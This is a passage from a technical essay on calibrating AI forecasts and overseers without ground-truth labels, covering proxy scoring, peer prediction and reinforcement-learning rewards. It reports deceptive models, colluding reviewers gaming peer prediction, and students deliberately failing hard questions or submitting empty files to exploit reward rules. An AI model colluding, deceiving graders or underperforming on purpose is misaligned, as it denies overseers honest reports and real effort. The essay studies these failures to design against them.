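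No correction is possible in some groups. If the reviewer passes 80% of both the correct and the incorrect patches of a certain kind, the verdicts on those patches contain no information about which ones work. In that case e1 = 0.2 and e0 = 0.8, and the correction divides by zero.

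## What can be done when no true outcome is ever observed?

Agreement among reviewers isn't a full substitute for clean labels because it can't reveal an error they all share, as the empty-input example in the previous section showed. Each report is the true probability plus an error, so if the true probability were 0.3 lower and every reviewer's error 0.3 higher, no report would change. Disagreements don't reveal the shared error either, because subtracting one report from another cancels it.

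Agreement is more useful when people's errors are mostly independent. In *Collective inference of the truth of propositions from crowd probability judgments*, Stinson, van den Bosch and colleagues (2025) had 376 people rate the probability of 1,200 general-knowledge claims. A typical person was right about 62% of the time, and averaging many people's log-odds raised this to about 77%. Also correcting for each person's accuracy and miscalibration gave the best results, about 82%. An algorithm that inferred these traits from the ratings alone did about as well as one that learned them from 600 claims with known answers.

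Calibrated group probabilities were harder to get. Adding everyone's log-odds, which would be correct if their evidence were independent, gave highly overconfident probabilities, while averaging the log-odds gave underconfident ones. The calibrated probabilities lie between the two, and Stinson and colleagues needed claims with known answers to find them.

### Choosing overseers without clean labels

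A shared error can also change which overseer a developer should prefer. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) construct two worlds that can't be told apart without clean labels but require opposite choices. In code-review terms, suppose that half of all patches are long, half have tidy comments and half include new tests, independently of each other. The student's features cover length and comments but not tests.

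Reviewer 1 starts at 0.5, adds 0.2 for a long patch, 0.1 for tidy comments and 0.1 for new tests, and subtracts the same amounts when those features are absent. Reviewer 2 treats comments the same way but reverses the signs for length and tests. In world A, the true probability is 0.5 plus 0.05 for length and 0.1 for tests, again with the signs reversed when the feature is absent. In world B, length and tests count against a patch by the same amounts. The table gives the mean squared distance from the true probability:

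| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | 0.0325 | 0.1125 |
| Student trained on reviewer 1 | 0.0425 | 0.0825 |
| Reviewer 2 | 0.1125 | 0.0325 |
| Student trained on reviewer 2 | 0.0825 | 0.0425 |
| Student trained on 5/8 reviewer 1, 3/8 reviewer 2 | 0.0200 | 0.0300 |
| Student trained on 3/8 reviewer 1, 5/8 reviewer 2 | 0.0300 | 0.0200 |
| Student trained on equal shares | 0.0225 | 0.0225 |

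The patches, the reports and the trained students are the same in both worlds. But a student trained on reviewer 1 is worse than reviewer 1 in world A and better in world B. The best mixture also gives a larger share to a different reviewer in each world. Equal shares give a loss only 0.0025 higher than the best mixture, and Li and Cai prove that no method can guarantee a smaller gap in both worlds without clean labels.

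Even a developer who knew each reviewer's accuracy could choose badly, because a reviewer's value depends on which of its errors the student can learn. Suppose one reviewer's reports are too high or too low by 0.2, depending on whether the patch has new tests, and another's are too high or too low by 0.1, depending on the patch's length. The first reviewer has four times the squared error, but the student can't see tests, so it averages that error away. It can see length, so it learns the second reviewer's error in full. The usual method for combining forecasters with unrelated errors weights each by the inverse of its squared error. Here, that would give the second reviewer 80% of the weight and add 0.0064 to the student's squared error, while training on the less accurate reviewer alone would add nothing.

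With a single overseer, this is the earlier misfit result. With several, Li and Cai show that weighting overseers by accuracy can add arbitrarily many times as much error as the best weighting. In one of their examples, two groups of overseers each have an average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one group and 6 with the other.

A modest number of clean labels can be enough to choose the overseers' weights. With m overseers, the best weights depend on at most m − 1 unknown numbers, however large the student is. For yes-no outcomes, the theorem implies that weights chosen with n clean labels add at most (m − 1)/(4n) to the student's squared error on average. With two reviewers and 100 labels, this bound is 0.0025, which equals the error added by equal shares in the example, so the labels become clearly worthwhile only above 100. With 1,000 labels, the bound is 0.00025.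 The labels also have to cover the kinds of patches that matter, and a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of missing a kind that makes up 1% of patches.

Whether training on an overseer would help at all is a separate question that also takes clean labels to answer. In simulations that allowed a 10% chance of any mistake, it took 175 labels for 2 distinct overseers and 749 for 256. For duplicate overseers, it took only about 100, regardless of how many there were.

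These label counts apply to squared loss and to a student that is linear in its labels, such as one that trains only its last layer. The theory doesn't cover other proper rules or ordinary fine-tuning of a whole network. All of the experiments use synthetic data, so nobody knows yet how often developers would misjudge the value of real overseers by relying on their accuracy. The impossibility result is more general, because any training method would produce the same students in both worlds.

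### Borrowing calibration from a weaker model

A developer who never observes outcomes may still have reason to trust one model's calibration. Language models are often well calibrated after pretraining but become overconfident during the later training that makes them more useful. In *Calibration without Ground Truth*, Kong, Song and colleagues (2026) use a weaker, calibrated model as a reference for correcting a stronger one. Their method changes the strong model's forecasts only as much as needed to make them compatible with the reference, rather than training the strong model to copy it.

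Suppose the strong model gives half of the patches a probability of 0.1 and the other half 0.7. The reference gives every patch 0.5 and is calibrated, so half of all patches are correct. The strong model's forecasts average 0.4, which means they can't both be right. If a and b are their replacements, then a + b has to equal 1. Under the Brier rule, the distance to minimize is

½(a − 0.1)² + ½(b − 0.7)²,

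and the closest pair is a = 0.2 and b = 0.8.

This correction lowers the loss by the same amount whatever the truth is. Since half of the patches are correct, we can write the true frequencies in the two groups as 0.2 + t and 0.8 − t. The strong model's extra Brier loss was

½(0.1 + t)² + ½(0.1 − t)² = 0.01 + t²

before the correction, and it is t² afterwards. The improvement is 0.01 even if the strong model has the groups backwards and the true frequencies are 0.8 and 0.2. In that case, though, the corrected model has an extra loss of 0.36, compared with 0.09 for the reference. The guarantee is only that the strong model improves on its former self.

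Kong and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for every strictly proper rule whose curve H is smooth. The expected loss falls by at least the average Bregman divergence between the old and new forecasts. The proof uses the same geometry as the misfit inequality, and the truth lies in the set of allowed answers because the reference is calibrated. The correction depends on the rule. Under the logarithmic rule, the forecasts in the example become 0.18 and 0.82, and the loss falls by 0.034.

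The method can find only errors that contradict the reference. Suppose the strong model forecasts 0.05 for half of the patches and 0.95 for the rest. These forecasts average 0.5, so the method doesn't change them if the reference is always 0.5, even if the true frequencies are 0.3 and 0.7. A more informative reference can reveal some of this overconfidence. Suppose the reference is 0.4 for half of the patches and 0.6 for the rest, and the strong model's two forecasts are equally common in each group. In the 0.6 group, 60% of the patches are correct. Even if every patch in that group that the strong model rates at 0.95 is correct, 20% of those it rates at 0.05 must be correct too. Across both groups, then, at least 10% of the patches rated at 0.05 are correct. By symmetry, at most 90% of those rated at 0.95 are correct, so the method changes the forecasts to 0.1 and 0.9.

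Kong and colleagues call two forecasters mutually calibrated if some pattern of outcomes would make both calibrated. They prove that a guaranteed improvement is possible exactly when the forecasters are not mutually calibrated. In the earlier example with signals A and B, both parties can be calibrated at once, so the method leaves a student's correct forecast of 0.8 unchanged. Training on the reviewer's reports would pull it down to 0.61.

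Whether the correction helps depends on the reference's calibration. If the true base rate in the first example is 0.4 instead of 0.5, the strong model may have been right already, and the correction raises its Brier loss by 0.01. The correction helps in that example only if the true base rate is above 0.45. For the Brier rule, the paper's bound guarantees an improvement if the typical (root-mean-square) change in the forecasts is more than twice the reference's typical calibration error. A developer without outcomes can measure the change but has no way to measure the calibration error.

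The experiments used three families of language models with about 8 billion parameters. The reference in each family was the base model, which has only had pretraining, and the strong model was the version trained to follow instructions. Both answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, a test of academic knowledge, and CommonsenseQA. The table gives ECE in percent. Temperature scaling, unlike the new method, used true answers:

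| Model and test | Reference | Strong model | After correction | After temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, MMLU-Redux | 3.3 | 12.5 | 6.6 | 5.8 |
| Llama 3.1, MMLU-Redux | 1.8 | 24.2 | 16.8 | 3.5 |
| Ministral 3, MMLU-Redux | 5.3 | 16.3 | 6.6 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3, CommonsenseQA | 6.0 | 13.9 | 3.9 | 5.2 |
| Llama 3.1, CommonsenseQA | 3.4 | 20.0 | 2.9 | 9.4 |
| Ministral 3, CommonsenseQA | 13.9 | 16.8 | 3.0 | 7.4 |

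The correction also lowered the Brier score by 8 to 18% in all six cases and never reduced accuracy. The first Llama row shows how much miscalibration can remain when the strong model's errors mostly don't contradict the reference. The last row is encouraging but hard to explain, because that reference was badly calibrated and the guarantee offers little assurance in that case. The method also needs enough unlabeled questions to estimate how often each pair of forecasts occurs, which is difficult for rare events.

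### Scoring a forecast against other forecasts

Correcting a model doesn't give reviewers a reason to be honest or careful. To give them one, a developer needs to score their reports against something other than true outcomes. *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) replaces the outcome with a proxy, which is another estimate of the probability. Under the quadratic rule, the best report is the average proxy, just as the best prediction for a student is the average label. Honesty is therefore optimal exactly when the proxy is unbiased, meaning that it averages out to the true probability, even if it is inaccurate on particular questions. A true outcome is an unbiased proxy, so ordinary scoring is a special case. The surrogate scoring rules in the previous section instead correct for known error rates in the verdicts.

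The natural proxy for the outcome is an average of other people's forecasts, which Witkowski and colleagues move away from 50% by doubling its log-odds. They tested this proxy on 98 questions from the Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting tournament, by checking how often it identified the better of two forecasters. With 30 questions, they estimate that proxy scores identified the better forecaster 73% of the time, compared with 82% for scores based on outcomes. With fewer than five questions, proxy scores did slightly better than outcome scores, probably because they are less noisy.

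If reviewers share an error, the proxy is biased, and a reviewer who avoids the error scores worse than those who make it. Suppose a kind of patch is correct 60% of the time, but the proxy is 0.8 because nearly everyone overlooks the same fault. A reviewer who notices the fault and reports 0.6 loses 0.04, while one who reports 0.8 loses nothing.

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) divides forecasters into two teams and explicitly rewards each person for predicting the other team's median forecast. The method is meant for questions that nobody can ever settle, such as how many deaths a policy would have prevented if a government had adopted it. A forecaster who expects the other team to be careful and unbiased should predict that it will find the right answer, and so should look for that answer too.

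That argument holds only if forecasters believe that careful work will lead others to the same conclusion, and that others will do the work. They also have to expect others to find any evidence they find themselves, because otherwise they gain by ignoring it. This last condition is easier to meet in a large team. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.5%.

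Karger and colleagues illustrate the main weakness with three people who estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century. They win a prize only if their answers match. They could all answer zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modeling. Each of these is an equilibrium because nobody gains by changing their answer alone. If everyone knows that one member of the group always does the careful work, only 500 million remains an equilibrium. Code reviewers could likewise all report 0.5 for every patch and get perfect scores.

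In a randomized experiment, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities that would be known within a month, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices. One group competed for prizes based on accuracy, and another for prizes based on how closely they matched a panel of expert forecasters, a method called reciprocal scoring. A control group entered a lottery for the same prizes. Errors are given in standard deviations relative to the control group's average, so lower is better. The median error was −0.53 for the group scored on outcomes, −0.52 for reciprocal scoring and −0.34 for the control group. On a second measure that used each person's full range of forecasts, scoring on outcomes did somewhat better than reciprocal scoring, at −0.61 compared with −0.51.

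This is good evidence that predicting other people can motivate as much effort as predicting events. But the people being predicted were experts with proven records, and they were more accurate than the participants. A developer has no such panel if the student model knows more than any available reviewer.

### How peer prediction works

Peer prediction scores a report by how much it helps to predict other reports, instead of by how close it is to them. Everyone giving the same answer then earns nothing, because an answer that never varies carries no information. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapt a mechanism of this kind to language models. It works as follows, with higher scores being better:

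1. Several participants answer the same question independently.
2. The mechanism picks one participant as the source and another as the target.
3. A separate model, the expert, states how probable the target's answer is without seeing the source's answer.
4. The expert sees the source's answer and states the probability again.
5. The source earns the increase in the logarithm of that probability.
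6. The expert earns the logarithm of each probability it stated, which gives it a reason to be honest because the logarithmic rule is proper.
7. The mechanism repeats this for every pair of participants and every expert, and averages the results.

Suppose half of all patches are correct and two reviewers have independent signals that are each right 80% of the time. Without reviewer 1's verdict, the expert gives a 50% chance that reviewer 2 passes a patch. If reviewer 1 passes it, the chance rises to 68%. An honest reviewer 1 therefore earns, on average,

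0.68 log(0.68/0.5) + 0.32 log(0.32/0.5) = 0.066.

The table compares this with other strategies. In the last three rows, both reviewers change their behavior and the expert has learned to expect it:

| What the reviewers do | Reviewer 1's average score |
|---|---|
| Both are honest | 0.066 |
| Reviewer 1 always says "pass" | −0.069 |
| Reviewer 1 reports the opposite of its signal | −0.205 |
| Both always say "pass" | 0 |
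| Both report the opposite of their signals | 0.066 |
| Both pass patches with an even number of characters | 0.693 |

A reviewer who expects the others to be honest does best by being honest too. Qiu and colleagues also prove that no other equilibrium gives a higher score, if all participants and experts start with the same beliefs and each participant can only report or distort its own private answer. When everyone is honest, the score is the mutual information between two answers, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, and distorting an answer can't increase that information.

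The last two rows show what the theorem doesn't rule out. If everyone reverses their verdicts, the score is as high as if everyone were honest. Reviewers can score ten times as high by basing their verdicts on something irrelevant that they can all observe. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because these verdicts don't come from the reviewers' private answers. This strategy fails if the expert can predict the verdicts from the patch alone, since the source's report then adds nothing. It works best when the participants can compute something that the expert can't, which is more likely when they are much more capable than the expert.

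When honest reviewers overlook the same fault, their verdicts also become easier to predict from one another, so shared errors can raise their scores. By contrast, a reviewer who knows something that no one else does has no incentive to reveal it, because reporting it doesn't help predict the others' verdicts.

Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is still approximately optimal when participants start with different beliefs, if there are enough participants and experts. For 95% confidence, their formula requires more than 600 participants and as many experts, assuming two possible answers, moderate differences in belief (the two constants in the theorem add up to 1) and a tolerance of 0.1 in the score. The main training experiment had four participants and one expert, so the theorem does not support its results.

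### Peer prediction with language models

For that experiment, the researchers first trained Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers to make it less truthful. They then tried to repair it without using any correct answers. Four copies of Llama, one instructed to deceive, answered questions from a set of about 37,000 in 85 fields. The expert had only 135 million parameters. For each question, the researchers paired an answer that scored high under peer prediction with one that scored low, and trained the damaged model on 120,000 such pairs to prefer the higher-scoring answer.

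This recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than having a model grade each answer directly, even when the grading model had 7 billion parameters. The study measured the accuracy of answers but not the calibration of probabilities, so a student trained this way could still be overconfident.

In a second set of experiments, Qiu and colleagues gave copies of the same model either honest or deceptive instructions and tested how well each method's scores separated the two. Direct judges did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction improved as the size gap widened and still worked when the participants were more than 100 times as large as the expert. They suggest that a capable expert can often work out the target's answer alone, whereas a weak one has to rely on the source. A deceptive source would therefore harm a weak expert's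 prediction more and receive a lower score.

The trend is uneven. When the participants were honest and deceptive versions of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the honest one scored higher on 79% of questions with a 360-million-parameter expert and on 80% with a 500-million-parameter expert. The figure was 44%, worse than chance, with a 3-billion-parameter expert, but 74% with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen expert. A developer therefore can't choose an expert by size alone.

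Detecting deception is also easier than detecting ordinary mistakes. The next table gives the correlation between each method's scores and whether the answer was correct, for participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters:

| Parameters of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Direct judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
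| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Peer prediction did better than the direct judge with small models but worse with large ones. The best judge beat the best expert, so a developer with a capable judge and no reason to fear deception should probably use the judge. All of these correlations are low, partly because a single answer can only be right or wrong. When the researchers averaged results by field, the correlation between peer prediction scores and accuracy was 0.50 overall, but it ranged from about 0.80 in mathematics to near zero in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Peer prediction seems to work best where careful reasoning leads different models to the same answer.

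Three of the four participants in the training experiment were honest, so these results could simply reflect a preference for the majority. The researchers checked this with two tests, one with equal numbers of honest and deceptive participants from different model families, and one with a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback. The advantage of weaker experts remained in both.

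Still, the majority matters in some settings. With four copies of Llama and a 7-billion-parameter expert, honest answers scored higher when one participant was deceptive, but deceptive answers scored higher when two or three were. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest answers still scored higher when two of the four participants were deceptive, but the results were mixed when three were. In slides about the work, Qiu and colleagues propose large and diverse groups, possibly including people, as a defense against collusion and hidden knowledge, but describe this as more of a heuristic than a robust solution. This defense also depends on the members making different mistakes.

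## What changes when the score is a reward in reinforcement learning?

So far the student has given probabilities for patches that someone else wrote. In reinforcement learning, the student writes the patch, states a probability that it is correct, and receives a score as its reward. Training makes responses with above-average rewards more likely, so higher scores are better here, and y = 1 means that the student's own patch is correct.

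The student can now influence the outcome it forecasts. Suppose the reward is the negative Brier score, −(p − y)². If the student's best patch has a 60% chance of being correct and the student honestly reports 0.6, its expected reward is −0.6 × 0.4 = −0.24. If it submits an empty file and reports 0, its reward is 0, the highest possible. The rule is still strictly proper, but the reward doesn't favor a good patch over a bad one, and a patch that is certain to fail is easy to write.

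In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this reward on a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, using two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of reading questions. The trained model's accuracy was at most 0.03% at every level of difficulty, and it was just as low with the logarithmic rule alone. When rewarded only for correctness, the same model solved 95% of the easy problems in one of the mathematics sets.

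### Adding a reward for correctness

The simplest remedy is to pay for correct answers as well. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use the reward

y − (p − y)².

| Stated p | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | −0.09 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.36 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 |

The added y doesn't depend on p, so honest reporting still maximizes the expected reward for any given patch. If the patch has a probability η of being correct, a student that reports p = η has an expected reward of η − η(1 − η) = η². This increases with η, so the student does best by writing the patch most likely to be correct. The 60% patch now earns 0.36 on average, and the empty file still earns 0.

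The same approach works with some other proper rules. Let the reward be λy − S(p, y), where λ is the payment for a correct answer and S is a proper loss. An honest student expects λη − H(η), where H is the curve from the first section, the expected loss of stating the truth. Better patches always earn more if the slope of this expression is never negative, which requires

λ ≥ H′(η) = S(η, 1) − S(η, 0) for every η.

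For the Brier rule, H′(η) = 1 − 2η, which is never above 1, so λ = 1 is just enough. It is also enough for the spherical rule. For the logarithmic rule, H′(η) = log((1 − η)/η), which is 4.6 when the chance of success is 1% and 9.2 when it is 0.01%. No fixed λ is large enough for every chance of success, so Damani and colleagues require a bounded rule.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages, and separately on mathematics problems. They compared their reward with a reward for correctness only:

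| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy, correctness only | Accuracy, with Brier term | ECE, correctness only | ECE, with Brier term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA | Six other datasets | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Mathematics | Five other datasets | 52.5% | 50.9% | 0.49 | 0.25 |

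With correctness as the only reward, the calibration error nearly equals the share of wrong answers in every row, as one would expect from a model that is nearly 100% confident in every answer. The Brier term greatly reduced this overconfidence with little loss of accuracy, but an error of 0.21 or 0.25 on unfamiliar questions is still large. On some unfamiliar datasets, the model's probabilities for answers that contradicted each other added up to more than 1.

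The reward accounts for most of the improvement. Damani and colleagues also asked their model to write an analysis of its uncertainty before stating a probability. Without this analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Adding the analysis to the model trained only for correctness reduced that model's error only from 0.37 to 0.34. A separate model trained to predict whether answers were correct did about as well on mathematics and nearly as well on HotpotQA, but this approach requires a second large model.

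Other researchers found a higher cost in accuracy. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, trained three models on mathematics with both rewards and averaged the results over six mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | Accuracy, correctness only | Accuracy, with Brier term | ECE, correctness only | ECE, with Brier term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% | 54.8% | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.6% | 66.0% | 0.32 | 0.16 |
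| Llama-8B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 59.5% | 52.1% | 0.35 | 0.29 |

This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns the best possible student and not how quickly training reaches it. The loss may occur because the Brier term weakens the incentive to improve on hard questions. Raising the chance of success from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.10 to the expected reward for correctness, but only 0.2² − 0.1² = 0.03 to the combined reward. Raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17 to the combined reward.

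Lee and Lee propose a reward that also uses r, the student's stated confidence in its reasoning. It subtracts a multiple of (p − r)² if the answer is correct and a multiple of r² if the answer is wrong. With Qwen2.5-7B, it lowered the calibration error from 0.22 to 0.18 and restored most of the lost accuracy. However, the added terms make the reward improper. If both multiples are 1, a student whose true probability of being correct is 0.7 maximizes its expected reward by stating about 0.58. Calibration may therefore have improved partly because this bias toward underconfidence offset the models' overconfidence, and the same reward could make a calibrated student underconfident.

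### Rewards that the student can exploit

Tan and colleagues work out which rewards make deliberate failure profitable. They let the payment for a correct answer depend on the stated probability, so the reward is f(p) for a correct answer and g(p) for a wrong one. They set three conditions:

- Interpretability: f rises with p and g falls, so confidence pays when the student is right and costs when it is wrong.
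- Proper scoring: the true probability is the best statement.
- Best effort: the expected reward of an honest student rises with its chance of being correct.

Only the third condition is new, and it is easy to check. The slope of the honest student's expected reward is f(η) − g(η), which is smallest at η = 0 because f rises and g falls. The condition therefore holds if a student that reports 0 gets at least as much reward when it is right as when it is wrong. The reward of Damani and colleagues just passes, because the student gets 0 in both cases. If the Brier term has a weight of 2, the student gets 1 − 2 = −1 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong, so the reward fails. The logarithmic rule also fails, because the student's loss when it is right is infinite.

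The next table gives an honest student's expected reward under three combined rewards that all pay 1 for a correct answer. A student that deliberately fails and says 0 earns 0 under each of them:

| Chance of being correct | Brier, weight 1 | Brier, weight 2 | Logarithmic, weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 0.30 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.00 | −0.19 |
| 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
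| 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

With a weight of 2, the honest student's expected reward is η − 2η(1 − η) = η(2η − 1), which is negative when η is below 0.5. With the logarithmic rule, it is η + η log η + (1 − η) log(1 − η), which is negative when η is below about 0.648. On questions where its chance of success is below the threshold, the student does better by deliberately spoiling its answer and reporting a probability of 0, which earns a reward of 0. It can still try on easier questions, because it can distinguish the answers it spoiled from the rest and report 0 only for the spoiled ones.

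The results on HotpotQA-Modified show this selective failure. Tan and colleagues removed two passages at random from each question in this dataset, so some questions lack the evidence needed to answer them. The table gives the accuracy of the 3-billion-parameter model after training:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Correctness and logarithmic, weight 1 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
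| Correctness and Brier, weight 2 | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Correctness and Brier, weight 1 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Correctness and logarithmic, weight 0.19 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.21 |

As the theory predicts, the logarithmic reward reduced accuracy more than the double Brier reward did, and both reduced it proportionally more on harder questions. With the double Brier reward, the model lost about a sixth of its correct answers on easy questions but more than half on hard ones. Some of the models replied "Unknown" with a confidence of zero.

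The damage varied greatly between datasets. On DeepMath-103K, a set of difficult mathematics problems, both rewards reduced accuracy to nearly zero. On the original HotpotQA, they reduced it by at most about one percentage point. A developer who tests such a reward only on questions the student can usually answer might therefore miss the problem. Average accuracy can also hide it, because accuracy on easy questions may be rising while the student stops attempting hard ones.

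The last row of the table shows how to use the logarithmic rule safely. With a weight of k, the best-effort condition is k·log((1 − p)/p) ≤ 1. Setting k to 1/log 202, about 0.19, satisfies it for every p above 1/203. The model in this experiment could state only 101 evenly spaced probabilities, the lowest of which was 1/202, so it never reached the range where failing would bring a higher reward than succeeding.

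The reward doesn't strictly need to be bounded. Tan and colleagues also test a reward of p for a correct answer and p + log(1 − p) for a wrong one. The penalty for a confident mistake is unlimited, but both rewards are 0 at p = 0, so the model gains nothing by failing deliberately. The rule's threshold weight is 1/(1 − c), which puts most of the emphasis on high thresholds. If the true probability is 0.7, stating 0.9 lowers the average reward by 0.130 and stating 0.5 lowers it by only 0.047, whereas the Brier rule penalizes both equally.

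Such asymmetry can offset a student's tendency toward overconfidence. Tan and colleagues ordered eight rewards by how heavily they penalize overconfidence relative to underconfidence. Rewards that penalize overconfidence more tended to produce less overconfident models, except in one experiment where many answers had the wrong format. However, a reward can be hard to learn from even if it gives the student no reason to fail. The unbounded reward reduced accuracy on easy DeepMath problems from 0.53 to 0.33.

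### When the optimizer changes the rule

A reward can satisfy all these conditions and still produce an overconfident student if the training algorithm rescales it. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common algorithm for training language models, generates a group of responses to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, then divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, determines how much more or less likely training makes that response.

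The division causes trouble when every response in the group faces the same outcome. Suppose the student repeatedly rates a given patch that has an 80% chance of being correct, with half of its responses saying 0.78 and half 0.82. The reward is −(p − y)². The table gives the advantage of saying 0.82, before and after the division:

| Outcome | Probability | Advantage before division | Standard deviation | Advantage after division |
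|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch is correct | 0.8 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 1 |
| Patch is wrong | 0.2 | −0.032 | 0.032 | −1 |
| Average | | 0 | | 0.6 |

Before the division, the two reports have the same average score, as they should, because both are 0.02 from the truth. The penalty when the patch is wrong is four times as large as the gain when it is correct, but occurs a quarter as often. The division makes the penalty and the gain equal in size, so the more confident report then has the higher average score.

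Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, give a general formula. Let q(k) be the true probability of outcome k and σ(k) the standard deviation of the rewards when k occurs. With large groups, training moves the student toward probabilities proportional to q(k)/σ(k) instead of q(k), apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero. For a yes-no event, the effective target is

(η/σ(1)) / (η/σ(1) + (1 − η)/σ(0)).

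If the student's reports cluster tightly around p with a standard deviation of s, each σ is approximately s times the slope of the reward. Under any smooth proper rule with threshold weight w, the slope is (1 − p)w(p) when the patch is correct and −p·w(p) when it is wrong. Therefore

σ(1) ≈ s(1 − p)w(p), σ(0) ≈ s·p·w(p).

Both s and w(p) cancel, which leaves an effective target of

ηp / (ηp + (1 − η)(1 − p)).

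When η and p are both 0.8, this is 0.64/0.68, or about 0.94. The result doesn't depend on the scoring rule, so switching from the Brier rule to the logarithmic rule wouldn't help.

The target then moves as the student does. Under the formula, the target odds are the true odds multiplied by the student's current odds. For the 80% patch, the true odds are 4 to 1. A student at 0.8 is also at 4 to 1, so its target is 16 to 1. Once it reaches 16 to 1, its target is 64 to 1, or 0.985. The target is always higher than the student's current probability, so the student drifts toward 1. If the true probability is below 1/2, the student drifts toward 0 instead.

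When reports are tightly clustered, dividing by the standard deviation makes every smooth proper rule behave like the linear rule from the first section. A report's advantage is then its distance above the group average, divided by s, if the patch is correct, and the negative of that amount if the patch is wrong.

Soft labels still have this problem if they vary for the same input. When the reward compares the student's report with one reviewer's probability, the division makes each label pull the student's reports toward it with equal force, however far away it is. The reports therefore settle near the median label. For the patches in the second section, which reviewers rated at 0.4, 0.6 or 0.95 equally often, the student would learn to report about 0.60 instead of the average, 0.65. Yes-no labels are the extreme case, because their median is 0 or 1. If an AI overseer always gives the same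 probability for the same input, the median and the average are equal, so the division doesn't change the target.

*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) demonstrated the drift in two experiments with a logarithmic reward. In the first, a minimal model predicted random yes-no outcomes for 20 categories of questions. With ordinary GRPO, it learned to state the lowest available probability when the true probability was below 1/2 and the highest when it was above 1/2. In the second, Qwen3-4B predicted whether reducing a gene's activity would strongly affect cells, with laboratory results as the outcomes.

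| Algorithm | ECE, simulated data | Accuracy, simulated data | ECE, gene experiments | Accuracy, gene experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.67 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.75 | 0.036 | 0.68 |

Two other common algorithms, PPO and RLOO, don't divide by the standard deviation, and both produced well-calibrated models. Accuracy was nearly the same with and without the division, so a developer who checked only accuracy would miss the problem.

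Ye and colleagues' system, AlphaBet, confirms this on a larger model and on questions with more than two answers. A language model searches dated news articles and, at several dates before the result is known, forecasts events such as policy decisions. The reward is a proper score against the eventual outcome, without the division. On 230 later events, training raised accuracy from 41.6% to 50.5% and lowered the Brier score, summed over the possible answers, from 0.731 to 0.626.

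When Ye and colleagues put the division back, both the Brier and the logarithmic scores steadily worsened during training, regardless of which one was the reward. Accuracy stayed about the same. Murphy's decomposition showed that most of the damage was to calibration rather than resolution. The forecasts became too extreme in these runs, but Ye and colleagues point out that with several possible answers, the division can also flatten a forecast or move probability from one answer to another.

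The distortion is weaker when the student writes a different patch in each response. Each patch then has its own outcome, and correct and wrong patches share one standard deviation, so dividing by it mainly changes how much each prompt counts in training. But if the student gives the same answer every time, the whole group again has one outcome, and the distortion is as strong as before. Damani and colleagues and Tan and colleagues both left out the division. Removing it is a small change to the algorithm, so a developer who trains stated probabilities has little reason to keep it.

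### Using the probability of choosing an answer

A student that chooses from a short list doesn't need to state a probability separately, because the model already has a probability of choosing each option. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Decision Models*, discuss a simple reward for this case, which they credit to an open-source project. The student picks answer a at random with its own probability p_a and receives

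y_a − p_a,

where y_a is 1 if that answer is correct and 0 otherwise.

Suppose there are two options, "merge" and "reject", and merging is right for 60% of patches of a certain kind. If the student chooses "merge" 80% of the time, its average reward is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 for "merge" and 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 for "reject", so training makes "reject" more likely. Once the student chooses "merge" 60% of the time, both average rewards are 0 and training no longer favors either option. With a reward of y_a alone, the average would be 0.6 for "merge" and 0.4 for "reject", so training would push the student to choose "merge" every time.

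The general proof takes one line. The basic method of reinforcement learning multiplies the reward by the gradient of log p_a, which is the direction in the model's parameters that makes answer a more likely. Since p_a∇log p_a = ∇p_a, the average update is

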